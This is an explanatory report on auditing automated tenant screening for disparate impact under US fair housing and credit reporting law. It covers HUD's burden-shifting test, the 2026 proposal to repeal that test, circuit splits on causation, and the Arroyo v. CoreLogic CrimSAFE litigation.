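# Auditing automated tenant screening for disparate impact under fair housing law

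## What is automated tenant screening, and which laws govern it?

Automated tenant screening is the use of software to check the backgrounds of rental applicants and turn the findings into a report, flag, score or recommendation. Housing providers, meaning the landlords and property managers who decide on applications, buy the service from screening companies. Two federal statutes govern most tenant screening in the United States. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, or FCRA, regulates the accuracy and disclosure of the files that companies compile on consumers.

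Housing providers once learned about applicants from references and word of mouth. In the 1990s, courts and credit bureaus digitized their records, and companies began to build private databases on renters. The fullest official account of this industry is *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), one of the two agencies that enforce the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). It estimates that most housing providers now use screening reports. The estimate is indirect, based on a 2022 national survey in which 68 percent of renters had paid application fees, which usually cover the cost of a report. A TransUnion survey put the share of landlords who use some form of report at nine in ten, but TransUnion sells such reports.

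Figures for the size of the industry are even less certain. Screening companies do not have to register with the federal government, so nobody knows how many exist. An informal estimate from 2006 was 650, while *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a study by the advocacy group TechEquity, puts the number at up to 2,000. The CFPB puts annual revenue at about $1.3 billion, based on a private research firm's 2019 report, and the firm's 2022 edition implies roughly the same amount. These companies serve a rental market of about 45 million homes.

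### One application, from submission to decision

Suppose a woman applies online for an apartment in a large complex. She enters her name, date of birth, Social Security number, past addresses and income, agrees to a background check, and pays a fee. According to the CFPB, the fee is typically $40 to $59, and the screening company charges about $25 to $35 for the report.

The screening company first checks the applicant's identity. It validates her Social Security number and pulls her address history, and some companies also use facial recognition to compare a selfie with her identity card.

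The screening company then gets the applicant's credit history from one or more of the three nationwide bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Eviction and criminal records are harder to gather because they are spread across more than 13,000 federal, state and local courts, and no single government database collects them. Screening companies therefore often buy them from data brokers, who may purchase records in bulk and update them only occasionally. Some datasets are never updated after purchase, according to HUD (2024) guidance on screening rental applicants, so later changes to a court record don't reach the report. (HUD, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, enforces the Fair Housing Act together with the Department of Justice.) Many companies also search sex offender registries and the Treasury's sanctions list.

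The software must then determine which of these records are the applicant's. Court files vary in the identifying details they include, and some jurisdictions withhold details for privacy. A loose matching rule can attribute a stranger's record to her (a false match), while a strict rule can miss a record that is hers. The CFPB found that companies rarely pay more than a dollar for a credit report or court record but pay about seven dollars for a manual verification. Only five of the 17 companies it examined advertised any manual checking.

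Once the company has assembled the file, it either passes it to the landlord unchanged or runs it through a filter or a scoring model. The output may be a recommendation to accept the applicant, reject them, or accept them with conditions, such as a larger deposit or an extra fee.

The housing provider then makes the formal decision, with varying amounts of independent judgment. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) drew on surveys of about 600 landlords in California, Georgia and North Carolina, and found that 36.5 percent followed the screening report's recommendation without further review. TechEquity warns that its Georgia and North Carolina samples, 100 landlords each, are modest.

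If the report played a part in a rejection, the housing provider owes the applicant an adverse action notice. HUD's *Program Requirements and Best Practices Regarding Denial of Admission*, written for owners of subsidized buildings, lists what the notice must contain: the screening company's name, address and telephone number, the right to a free copy of the report within 60 days, and the right to dispute errors in it. Employers must warn job applicants before acting on a background report, but housing providers have no such duty, so a renter may not learn which company screened her until she has lost the apartment. Some renters never find out. The CFPB cites evidence that many landlords do not know of the notice requirement, and only 3 percent of the roughly 2,200 tenants in TechEquity's surveys could name the company that had screened them.

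### Who sets the criteria

Companies sell three kinds of tenant screening products, and an auditor needs to know which one a housing provider bought because that determines whose rule the audit is testing.

A raw screening report lists an applicant's credit, eviction and criminal records without making a recommendation. The housing provider evaluates the report using its own standards, written or unwritten. The screening company influences the decision by choosing which records to collect and how to match them to applicants.

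A record filter applies fixed rules to the applicant's file and flags the applicant when a record meets them. The CFPB calls these "knock-out" rules. Typical rules flag an income below three times the rent, an open bankruptcy or an unpaid eviction judgment. The housing provider picks the rules, but HUD observed that screening companies decide which options to offer and whether to include default settings. A housing provider who keeps the defaults has in practice adopted the company's criteria. Some filters also hide the underlying record from leasing staff, who see only that the filter found something disqualifying.

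A screening score is a single number, often with a recommendation to accept or decline, that a model computes from the applicant's data to predict how the tenancy will go. The screening company chooses the variables and their weights, and usually keeps both secret. The housing provider may do no more than apply a minimum score. The company also decides what counts as a bad tenancy, so two companies' scores for the same applicant may predict different outcomes. According to the CFPB, TransUnion's score counts evictions, three or more late payments and insufficient funds, whereas RealPage, a large seller of property management software, has used payment defaults, the balance owed at departure and the share of tenants moving out.

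The difference between a filter and a score has already mattered in court. *A Home for Digital Equity*, an article in the *California Law Review*, uses it to distinguish CrimSAFE, which flagged criminal records using parameters that housing providers set, from the SafeRent score, which an algorithm calculated.

It is unclear how common each product is. In TechEquity's surveys, 60 percent of landlords said they received reports with some AI-generated score or recommendation, and 17.4 percent said they received predictions about matters such as late rent or property damage. But companies disclose so little about their software that landlords may be unable to tell a learned model from a fixed rule. The surveys also seem at odds with the CFPB's impression that small independent owners prefer to use their own discretion. TechEquity found that owners of one to four units were more likely than larger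 owners to follow a recommendation without reviewing it (38.9 percent versus 33.5 percent), though most of that gap comes from California, and in North Carolina it was less than half a percentage point.

### The Fair Housing Act

The Act prohibits housing discrimination on seven grounds: race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status, which covers pregnancy and households with children under eighteen. In its 2024 guidance, HUD interpreted "sex" to include sexual orientation and gender identity. HUD has since withdrawn the 2021 memorandum on which it based that interpretation, according to *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026), written for the National Low Income Housing Coalition.

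The Fair Housing Act's central prohibition makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a dwelling, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of a protected characteristic. The quoted words cover much more than a landlord's outright refusal. Following a federal court in Connecticut, HUD argued that a screening company can be liable as well as its customer, because Congress banned an outcome without specifying who must cause it. Courts have not settled this question. The Act exempts some small owners, such as one who lives in a building with no more than four units.

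Discrimination under the Act takes two forms. Disparate treatment is intentional unequal treatment because of a protected characteristic. For example, a housing provider might reject Black applicants who have had an eviction filing in the past seven years but waive that rule for white applicants. Disparate impact is an unjustified, disproportionate harm from a neutral rule. If the provider applied the eviction rule to everyone and it turned away 30 of every 100 Black applicants and 12 of every 100 white applicants, the rule may still be unlawful even though nobody intended the gap. A three-step test lets the defendant justify the rule and the plaintiff respond by proposing a less harmful one. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact, but since April 2025 a presidential order has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

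Automated screening tends to shift disputes toward disparate impact. Software that applies one threshold to every applicant leaves little room for a leasing agent's favoritism, but it also repeats any flaw in that threshold at every building that uses it.

GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reports that HUD's tenant screening guidance was no longer on the department's website by February 2025. HUD told the GAO that it had taken the guidance down for a policy review but that it remained in effect. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026), published in April, announced that the department had withdrawn, effective September 17, 2025, a companion document on digital advertising issued the same day as the screening guidance. Neither that notice nor a second one in July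 listed the screening guidance. The guidance was never binding, but the Fair Housing Act is, and the April notice acknowledges that people may still sue under the Act within two years of the alleged discrimination.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) treats a screening report as a consumer report and the company that sells it as a consumer reporting agency. Three of the duties the Act imposes matter most for rental applicants.

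The screening company must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". Because this duty concerns procedures, a single wrong record does not prove a violation, but a careless method of matching records may. On request, the company must also tell a consumer what her file contains and where the information came from. The housing provider, not the screening company, must give the adverse action notice. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew three advisory opinions that had explained the accuracy and disclosure duties. They covered matching by name alone, sealed or outdated records, and file disclosure. The statutory duties did not change.

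None of these duties concerns discrimination. A landlord can rely on accurate reports and still apply a rule that excludes far more Black than white applicants for no good reason. A well-justified rule can also reject the wrong person because of a false match, so an audit under one statute does not replace an audit under the other.

### State law and housing vouchers

States and cities regulate both the content of screening reports and how housing providers may use them. The FCRA sets no time limit on reporting convictions, but nine states, including California, New York and Washington, limit it to seven years, according to a 2022 CFPB count. New Jersey and San Francisco restrict the use of criminal records in choosing tenants, and Philadelphia bars housing providers from rejecting applicants based on a credit score alone. Federal law can override state rules on credit reporting, but the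 National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) holds that laws aimed at users of reports, such as landlords, generally remain in force.

States also fill a large gap in federal law on housing vouchers, which are public subsidies that pay most of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the housing provider. The GAO counts more than 2.3 million households in the main federal program. The Fair Housing Act does not list source of income as a protected characteristic, so refusing vouchers does not by itself violate the Act. Some states forbid the refusal, including California since 2020, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist. Where no such law applies, a challenger has to connect vouchers to a protected group. The National Fair Housing Alliance and two Pennsylvania groups tried this in a 2024 complaint to HUD against Tenant Turner, whose software allegedly kept voucher holders from booking viewings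 and so screened them out before they could apply. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists the complaint as one of race discrimination, then still pending.

### What an audit is, and who runs one

An audit of tenant screening is a documented test of a screening rule's outcomes, inputs or records against a stated standard. An auditor can test outcomes by measuring who passes, inputs by examining which facts the rule counts and whether they bear on tenancy, and records by checking that each file is up to date and describes the right person. The standard may come from a statute, a settlement or a statistical convention, but the auditor has to name it, because a ten-point gap between two groups can't be judged a pass or a failure without a standard for how large a gap matters.

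Fair housing groups have long used paired testing, in which two people who are alike except for race, disability or another protected trait inquire about the same apartment. This method is good at exposing unequal treatment but poorly suited to software that applies the same filter to everyone. If both testers have the same credit and court records, the software will return the same answer, even if those records are unevenly distributed across the population. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that anyone with access to a screening algorithm can simulate its decisions for single cases or whole populations, which is not possible with a human leasing agent.

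Auditing requires access to models or data, and that access depends on who conducts the audit. Screening companies hold the model, and according to NCLC's *New Guidance Suggests Remedies for Tenant Screening Practices*, HUD's guidance urged them to monitor it for civil rights compliance. As of 2022, however, the CFPB knew of no objective validation of any company's model. Housing providers can compare their own acceptances and denials but often have too few of them; one property manager told the CFPB that it had too few units for robust analysis. Regulators can investigate, but the GAO notes that federal agencies generally enforce broader laws rather than monitor these tools directly. In lawsuits, experts may get the applicant data through the court, and NCLC expects a disparate impact claim to need statistics and probably an expert witness.

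Outside researchers usually don't have access to the screening model or applicants' files. TechEquity surveyed renters instead and found that Black and Latino respondents in California were about half as likely as white respondents to have an application accepted. It said this did not establish that automated screening caused the disparity.

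## What must be proved in a disparate impact case, and does the test still stand?

The main source for what each side must prove in a disparate impact case is HUD's regulation at 24 CFR 100.500, which sets out a three-step burden-shifting test. HUD proposed deleting the regulation in January 2026 but does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early December, so the test is still in force. Disparate impact claims would survive the deletion, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them.

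### The three steps

At step one, the plaintiff must prove that a particular practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The plaintiff is usually a rejected applicant, though HUD carries the same burden when it brings a case. The effect can be a harm that falls more heavily on a protected group, or it can be segregation, as when a rule keeps Black applicants out of a mostly white neighborhood. Because the regulation covers predictable effects, a plaintiff need not wait until a rule has rejected hundreds of people. In its guidance on tenant screening, HUD (2024) accepted national, state or local statistics as evidence. For example, if a county's eviction filings name Black renters far more often than white renters, those records can support a challenge to a rule against applicants with filings.

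The defendant must then prove that the practice is "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests". Collecting rent is such an interest, but a hypothetical or speculative link between the practice and rent collection is not enough. HUD took this to mean that only criteria well tailored to predict a tenant's behavior can be necessary, and it applied the same requirement to complex models. HUD also considered that a practice forbidden by another law cannot qualify as necessary. Philadelphia prohibits landlords from rejecting applicants on credit score alone, so under that view a landlord there could not defend the practice by arguing that it reduces missed rent.

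If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect. HUD gave the example of a policy that screens out people who would have caused no trouble, when a more targeted policy could do the same job. A plaintiff challenging a rule that counts every eviction filing might propose counting only the cases that the landlord won. She would have to show that the narrower rule reduces the disparity and still protects the landlord's income.

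| Step | Who must prove it | Audit question | Evidence to gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect | Plaintiff | If the housing provider dropped this one rule and kept the rest, how much would the gap between groups shrink? | The rule's exact settings; outcomes by group; census or court statistics where applicant data are missing |
| 2. Justification | Defendant | Do applicants who fail this rule go on to miss rent or break the lease more often than those who pass, and by how much? | Records of past tenancies; any validation of the score |
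| 3. Alternative | Plaintiff | Which other rule protects the same interest with a smaller gap? | Results of running the same applicants through each candidate rule |

Courts do not always word the steps this way. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont, used two versions in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (February 2026). Carmen Arroyo had sued the company behind CrimSAFE after her landlord refused to let her disabled son move in with her because of a shoplifting charge. For her claim about criminal records, the court quoted HUD's regulation. For a separate claim about disability, it wrote that the defendant need only "assert" a legitimate rationale and that the plaintiff must then show discrimination was the real reason. That wording comes from older cases and would require proof of motive, which disparate impact claims are not supposed to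 need. The difference did not affect the criminal records claim, which failed at step one, but a defendant in another case could try to rely on the second version.

### Why the Supreme Court accepted the doctrine

The 2015 case was *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. A Dallas nonprofit argued that a state agency had reinforced segregation by awarding too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black city neighborhoods and too few in mostly white suburbs. The Court ruled five to four that a plaintiff can bring such a claim without proving intent.

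The Court relied heavily on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which it read as referring to the consequences of an action rather than the motive behind it, as it had read similar language in employment law. It also relied on amendments that Congress made in 1988, one of which provides that the Act does not protect a person from exclusion because of a conviction for illegally making or distributing drugs. Such convictions correlate with race and sex, and the Court reasoned that Congress would not have needed this exemption unless the Act otherwise reached neutral rules with unequal effects. The Court also noted that the doctrine can expose "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus" that plaintiffs find hard to prove directly.

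The drug exemption still puts rejections for a conviction for making or distributing drugs outside disparate impact liability, so anyone auditing a criminal record filter should count them separately. The exemption does not mention possession, and it requires a conviction, so a pending charge does not qualify.

### The limits the Court set

The Court worried that a loose test would push landlords and agencies toward racial quotas, so it required more than a racial imbalance to prove a case. The plaintiff must identify a specific policy and show that it caused the disparity, which the Court called a "robust causality requirement". The Court warned that this could be hard because so many factors go into housing decisions.

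Arroyo's disability claim shows how the need for a specific policy can defeat a plaintiff. CoreLogic, the screening company, had told her that she needed a power of attorney to see her son's file, but he was not legally able to give one. The company's written procedure referred unusual requests to a supervisor, and the Second Circuit ruled that an employee's failure to follow written policy on one occasion is not itself a policy. Software makes a policy easier to prove in one respect, because a filter's settings are a written rule, whereas a leasing agent's habits may leave no record.

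Causation is harder to prove because screening rules overlap. The eviction rule turns away 30 of every 100 Black applicants and 12 of every 100 white applicants, but suppose the landlord also requires an income of three times the rent. If 24 of those 30 Black applicants and 8 of those 12 white applicants would fail the income requirement anyway, dropping the eviction rule would admit 6 more Black applicants and 4 more white applicants per hundred. The eviction rule would then account for two points of the gap in denials, although it flags the two groups at rates eighteen points apart. A plaintiff who sued over the eviction rule alone would have a weak case, and the income requirement would be the better target.

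### How the federal circuits differ on causation

Federal appeals courts disagree on how much the words "robust causality" add to step one of HUD's test. In a footnote to its CoreLogic opinion, the Second Circuit collected the positions of five circuits, including its own.

The Fifth Circuit went furthest when it concluded in 2019, in a case about Dallas-area apartment owners who refused housing vouchers, that the Supreme Court had announced "a more demanding test" than HUD's. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that a plaintiff must show not only a statistical disparity but also that the challenged policy, rather than some other factor or policy, caused it. The Eighth Circuit in 2017 and the Eleventh Circuit in an unpublished 2018 decision also required robust causality.

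The Second Circuit has given the phrase "robust causality" less weight. In a 2025 mortgage lending case, it declined to read the Supreme Court as requiring judges to use those words in jury instructions, though it agreed that a defendant is not liable for disparities it did not cause. In the CoreLogic case, it did not resolve what it called a "possible dispute" among the circuits, because its own precedents already require a direct relation between the practice and the harm. Applying that requirement, it ruled that the landlord, not the screening company, had caused the denial.

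These courts probably differ less than their language suggests. HUD's regulation has always required the plaintiff to prove that the practice caused the effect, and no circuit in the footnote would accept a difference in acceptance rates alone. The courts differ in how thoroughly the plaintiff must rule out other explanations. An auditor who doesn't know where a case might be filed should prepare for the Ninth Circuit's version and measure how much each screening rule contributes to the disparity when the others stay in place.

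### From the 2013 rule to the 2026 proposal

HUD first put the test into a regulation in February 2013, drawing on Fair Housing Act decisions, rulings by its own administrative law judges, and employment law. After *Inclusive Communities*, HUD asked the public in 2018 whether the rule needed to change. In September 2020 it adopted a revised version that it said would implement the Court's decision. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked that version a month later, before it took effect, and in March 2023 HUD formally restored the 2013 rule with minor changes. As a result, the 2013 test has applied continuously since HUD issued it.

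In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to review every regulation that imposes such liability and consider amending or repealing it. HUD moved quickly at first. *HUD Sends Disparate Impact Rule Changes to OMB* (Blackwell and Springer, 2025), written for the National Low Income Housing Coalition, reported that the department had sent a final rule to the White House for review that August.

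However, the rule HUD published on January 14, 2026, was only a proposal. It would delete section 100.500 and a related sentence elsewhere in HUD's regulations, and leave questions about disparate impact to the courts (HUD, 2026). HUD gave the public 30 days to comment instead of its usual 60. It argued that the regulation no longer reflects current case law, and cited *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled that judges must interpret statutes independently rather than defer to an agency's reading.

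In a supplemental notice in August, HUD (2026) proposed to remove disparate impact from its regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. The Justice Department had removed it from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. HUD's change would affect housing agencies and other recipients of HUD money. HUD reopened the comment period only for the Title VI changes, not for section 100.500.

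*FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, described the January proposal as still pending after the August notice, on which comments closed on October 9. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December 2026. HUD could publish one at any time, so anyone relying on section 100.500 should check the Federal Register first.

### What repeal would change

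Repealing HUD's regulation would remove the codified test but not disparate impact liability. The prohibition comes from a statute, which only Congress can repeal, and the Supreme Court's interpretation of that statute binds lower courts whether or not HUD has a regulation. HUD made much the same point in justifying the short comment period, stating that its proposal "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations".

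That understates how a repeal would affect litigation. In the CoreLogic case, the Second Circuit quoted section 100.500 for each of the test's three steps. It could keep using that framework after a repeal because it had already applied it in a 2016 decision, but a court without such a precedent would be freer to choose a test more favorable to defendants. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), state attorneys general who objected to the proposal argued that the regulation reduces litigation burdens, and that removing it would confuse housing providers and create more work for state agencies.

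The proposal would also hurt people who cannot afford a lawsuit. Anyone can file a discrimination complaint with HUD for free, and HUD may then investigate and bring a case. The ACLU (2026) warned in its comment that the proposal would effectively deny many victims of unlawful discrimination access to that process.

Employment law gives some idea of how a version of the test that favors defendants might look. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. As Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reported for Courthouse News Service, the office proposed changes at every step:

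- Plaintiffs would have to meet a robust causality requirement and rule out outside factors.
- Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful, and practices such as background checks would be presumptively job-related.
- Any alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

The opinion concerns employers, and courts do not have to follow it. But if a court applied the same reasoning to housing, the largest change would be at step two, where a landlord who now has to prove that an eviction rule is necessary might only have to show that it is plausible.

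### HUD's enforcement since September 2025

HUD has already stopped pursuing most of these cases, whatever happens to the regulation. In a memorandum of September 16, 2025, HUD told its fair housing staff to prioritize cases with strong evidence of intentional discrimination. The National Association of Realtors, in *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents*, took this to mean that HUD will not use the disparate impact theory at all. The legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor described such claims as "seemingly off the table" for the rest of the administration, though it expected a future Democratic administration to revive them. Even before the memorandum, HUD had reportedly planned to dismiss seven major disparate impact cases, including some in which it had already found violations (Springer 2025, *NLIHC Joins Letter Opposing HUD Plans to Dismiss Housing Discrimination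 Cases*).

The department also withdrew much of its guidance. Its April 2026 notice listed eight documents, including a 2022 memorandum on applying fair housing law to criminal records. In *Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents*, HUD's general counsel, Woll, lists thirteen more withdrawals, including the 2016 guidance on which that memorandum was based. According to the trade group CARH, HUD also rescinded a 2015 notice for public housing agencies and owners of federally assisted housing on excluding arrest records from housing decisions.

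The 2024 screening guidance may have been withdrawn even though it appears on neither list, because the lists are incomplete. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the September 2025 withdrawals included a 2016 paper, "Proving Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases After Inclusive Communities", which is also missing from both. HUD's assurance to the GAO about the screening guidance predates the September memoranda, so the guidance's current status is uncertain.

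Complaint figures since then are incomplete. The National Fair Housing Alliance's (NFHA) *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counted 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. More than 55 percent concerned disability. Both totals cover only private fair housing groups and the Justice Department, because HUD refused for the first time to share its own data or those of the state and local agencies it funds. Smith (2026), in *NFHA strongly condemns HUD's rollback of rights for disabled residents*, put the full 2024 total at more than 32,000, which implies that HUD and the state and local agencies handled about a quarter of that year's complaints.

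NFHA does not believe discrimination fell. It points out that federal funding cuts forced some fair housing groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services, leaving people with fewer places to complain. This explanation is plausible, although NFHA leads the coalition that lost the money. The report sorts complaints by protected characteristic and type of transaction rather than legal theory, so its totals do not show how many people challenged a neutral screening rule.

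### What the 2024 guidance asked of landlords and vendors

Even if HUD no longer supports it, the 2024 guidance is still a detailed federal account of how the three steps apply to tenant screening, and an auditor can use it as a checklist.

HUD advised landlords to publish written screening policies detailed enough for renters to tell in advance whether they would qualify. When a report recommended denial, landlords were supposed to check independently whether the record was disqualifying under that policy. HUD also advised them to let applicants contest a record's relevance as well as its accuracy. It wanted landlords to disregard eviction cases that the tenant had won, waive an income minimum when someone else would pay the rent, and avoid screening existing tenants who had lived in the building without incident.

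Most of HUD's advice to screening companies concerned product design. HUD asked them not to offer options such as lifetime lookback periods for criminal records, and to make any default settings the least exclusionary ones. A report recommending denial was supposed to include dates, case numbers, outcomes and sources, along with the standard the applicant had to meet. When an applicant corrected an error, the company was supposed to send out a new report and apply the correction to every later screening of that person.

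HUD also described the civil rights monitoring it wanted from vendors, and this part comes closest to an audit plan. A company should check its model's inputs for protected characteristics and close proxies, then for combinations of other variables that reproduce them, because a model may shift weight to other factors once an obvious proxy is removed. It should test whether its records are less accurate for some groups than for others. It should also examine the model's results for unjustified disparities and keep the model interpretable enough to fix any it finds.

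### State tests that do not depend on HUD

Many states have their own disparate impact law, which a change in federal regulations does not alter. The most recent example is New Jersey, whose Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate impact rules on December 15, 2025, a month before HUD's proposal. Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports that the rules cover housing, employment, lending, contracting and public accommodations, and that they codify existing New Jersey case law under the state's Law Against Discrimination. Because the rules are based on state statute and court decisions, a New Jersey landlord should expect to justify a screening rule with disparate effects even if HUD repeals section 100.500.

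California and Massachusetts both recognize disparate impact claims in housing. California's legislature wrote a discriminatory effects provision into the state's housing discrimination statute, and Massachusetts's highest court recognized the claims in a 2016 decision that drew on *Inclusive Communities*. The California Civil Rights Department (2026), which enforces the state's law, objected to HUD's proposal and listed the use of criminal history among the practices that disparate impact law covers.

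In September 2026, the attorneys general of fourteen states, including California, Massachusetts, New York and Illinois but not New Jersey, issued joint guidance on these laws. Their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* defines an unjustified disparate impact as unnecessary and unfair harm from a neutral practice when less harmful options are available, which closely follows HUD's three steps. The attorneys general also take the position that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. The guidance covers lending, employment, education and health care as well as housing, and the attorneys general said they would continue to enforce the laws it describes.

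The federal government can still influence state enforcement because HUD pays state and local agencies to handle housing complaints. The National Law Review reported that a group of states sued over new conditions on those payments, alleging that HUD had barred the agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims even where state law expressly allows them. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia later agreed to drop what appears to be the same suit, according to Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes*. An agency that accepts the conditions might leave valid state claims to the attorney general or private lawyers.

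### The dispute over the doctrine

The administration's main objection is that disparate impact law presumes discrimination from unequal results. In the 2025 executive order, the president described a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" that arises from any difference in outcomes, even when everyone has had an equal opportunity to succeed. HUD developed the argument in its August notice, reasoning that an organization may not know its rules produce a disparity until it pays for an analysis, and that it then comes under pressure to consider race in order to equalize results. HUD considers that response unconstitutional in most circumstances. It also objected that the racial categories used in such analyses are arbitrary.

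Courts do not apply the presumption that the order describes. Under *Inclusive Communities*, a difference in outcomes does not prove disparate impact by itself, and the burden moves to the defendant only after the plaintiff has tied the difference to a specific practice. Arroyo did not get past this first step, even after a ten-day trial and an appeal. HUD's January proposal also contradicts itself. The department claimed that its regulations impose a presumption of discrimination whenever outcomes vary, but also that removing them would leave everyone's rights and obligations unchanged. If the regulations really created such a presumption, removing them would change those rights and obligations.

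HUD's August textual argument also has limited reach. It rests on a 2001 decision in which the Supreme Court read Title VI to prohibit only intentional discrimination, but the Court has read the Fair Housing Act to prohibit disparate impact as well. HUD's constitutional argument does not depend on the wording of either statute, so it could also be raised against the Fair Housing Act, and a future Supreme Court might accept it.

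Supporters of the doctrine argue that a ban on intentional discrimination alone would leave many harmful rules untouched. The California Civil Rights Department pointed out that zoning ordinances, English-only policies and occupancy limits can reflect and perpetuate housing bias even when nobody can prove a motive. NFHA's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), signed by civil rights groups, urged HUD to leave its regulation in place, and the fourteen attorneys general called disparate impact liability a longstanding and constitutional tool. The argument is especially strong for automated screening, which rarely produces a biased remark or an inconsistent decision that a plaintiff could use as evidence of intent.

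The administration has a stronger argument about cost. A landlord with forty apartments can't easily tell whether a purchased score has a disparate impact, and the companies that sell the scores disclose little that would help her. Keeping the test does not solve that problem, but repealing the regulation wouldn't either. The landlord would still be liable under the statute, and she would lose the clearest federal statement of what she has to prove.

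## Is the screening company responsible for a denial, or only the landlord?

A landlord who turns down an applicant can be liable under the Fair Housing Act no matter who supplied the screening report. Courts have had more trouble deciding when the screening company is liable too. In July 2023, two federal judges ruled in separate lawsuits against SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. A judge in Connecticut found after a trial that the company's criminal record filter had not denied anyone housing, and an appeals court upheld that result in February 2026. A judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a case about the company's screening score. The two products differed in who wrote the rule that applicants failed, which an auditor needs to know before deciding what to test.

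### Mikhail Arroyo's application

An accident in July 2015 left Mikhail Arroyo, a Latino man, unable to walk, talk or care for himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave a nursing home, and his mother, Carmen, applied to share a larger apartment with him in her building, ArtSpace Windham in Connecticut. WinnResidential, which manages more than 120,000 apartments nationwide, ran the building. *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), Judge Vanessa Bryant's post-trial decision in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, describes what happened next.

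On April 26, 2016, a leasing agent entered Mikhail's details into CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal record filter, and got a report almost instantly. It rated his credit "Accept with Conditions", but under criminal history it showed "Record(s) Found", with an instruction to verify that the records applied to him and to follow the building's screening policies. The agent could not verify the records because WinnResidential let only senior managers see them. She told Carmen Arroyo that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number.

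The record was a pending retail theft charge in Pennsylvania from 2014. Arroyo learned this only in December, after she sought help from the Connecticut Fair Housing Center. She sent her son's medical history to the Pennsylvania court, which withdrew the charge. She also filed a complaint against WinnResidential with a state commission. WinnResidential answered that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings and trusted its vendor's results. It accepted Mikhail in June 2017, ten days after a hearing and almost 14 months after rejecting him. It later paid $50,000 and agreed to train its staff in fair housing.

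WinnResidential had received a warning before the filter flagged Mikhail. On April 4, 2016, HUD issued guidance, since withdrawn, that a landlord could not justify excluding people for arrests that had not led to a conviction. CoreLogic emailed its customers a summary on April 15 and advised them to review their policies with a lawyer. A WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that she would talk to the legal department. Ten days later, the filter flagged Mikhail for a charge that had not led to a conviction.

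### Who controlled the filter

CoreLogic sold two criminal record products. CrimCHECK returned every record that matched an applicant, and CrimSAFE, which cost more, left out records the landlord considered irrelevant. For the same pool of applicants, CrimCHECK reported records for 14 percent and CrimSAFE for 6 percent.

A landlord set up CrimSAFE by filling in a grid with 36 rows for types of offense and four columns that separated felonies from lesser offenses and convictions from charges. In each cell the landlord entered a number of years, up to 99 for convictions and seven for charges, and the software flagged any matching record younger than that. Mikhail's charge was flagged because WinnResidential had chosen a long enough period to include it. The landlord also chose the wording of the result, which employees could open the full record, and whether to send a denial letter. Every new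 user could see the full record by default, so WinnResidential had to uncheck a box to hide it from leasing staff.

But CoreLogic designed the grid, and landlords could not change its rows or columns. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center's *Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023) lists other limits. CoreLogic decided each offense's category and which date to use in calculating a record's age. A landlord could not tell the software to flag only people with more than one record. The vandalism category included traffic accidents that caused damage, so a landlord who wanted to exclude vandals also had to exclude those drivers. CoreLogic's expert conceded that such accidents have no bearing on whether someone will be a suitable tenant.

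CoreLogic also had some influence over the settings that landlords did control. When customers asked what periods to enter, its managers told them what other landlords had chosen, but said the decision was the customer's. According to one training slide, failing to configure the grid would "result in high declines", so a landlord who left it blank would have turned away many people under a rule it had not chosen.

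### How the trial court changed its answer

Arroyo and the fair housing center sued CoreLogic in 2018, claiming that CrimSAFE had an unjustified disparate impact on Black and Latino renters. CoreLogic objected in its *Reply Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* that it was not a landlord, did not set the criteria and did not know applicants' race. Judge Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut refused to dismiss the case in her *Memorandum of Decision on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2019). HUD later adopted her reasoning that the Fair Housing Act bans an outcome, regardless of who causes it.

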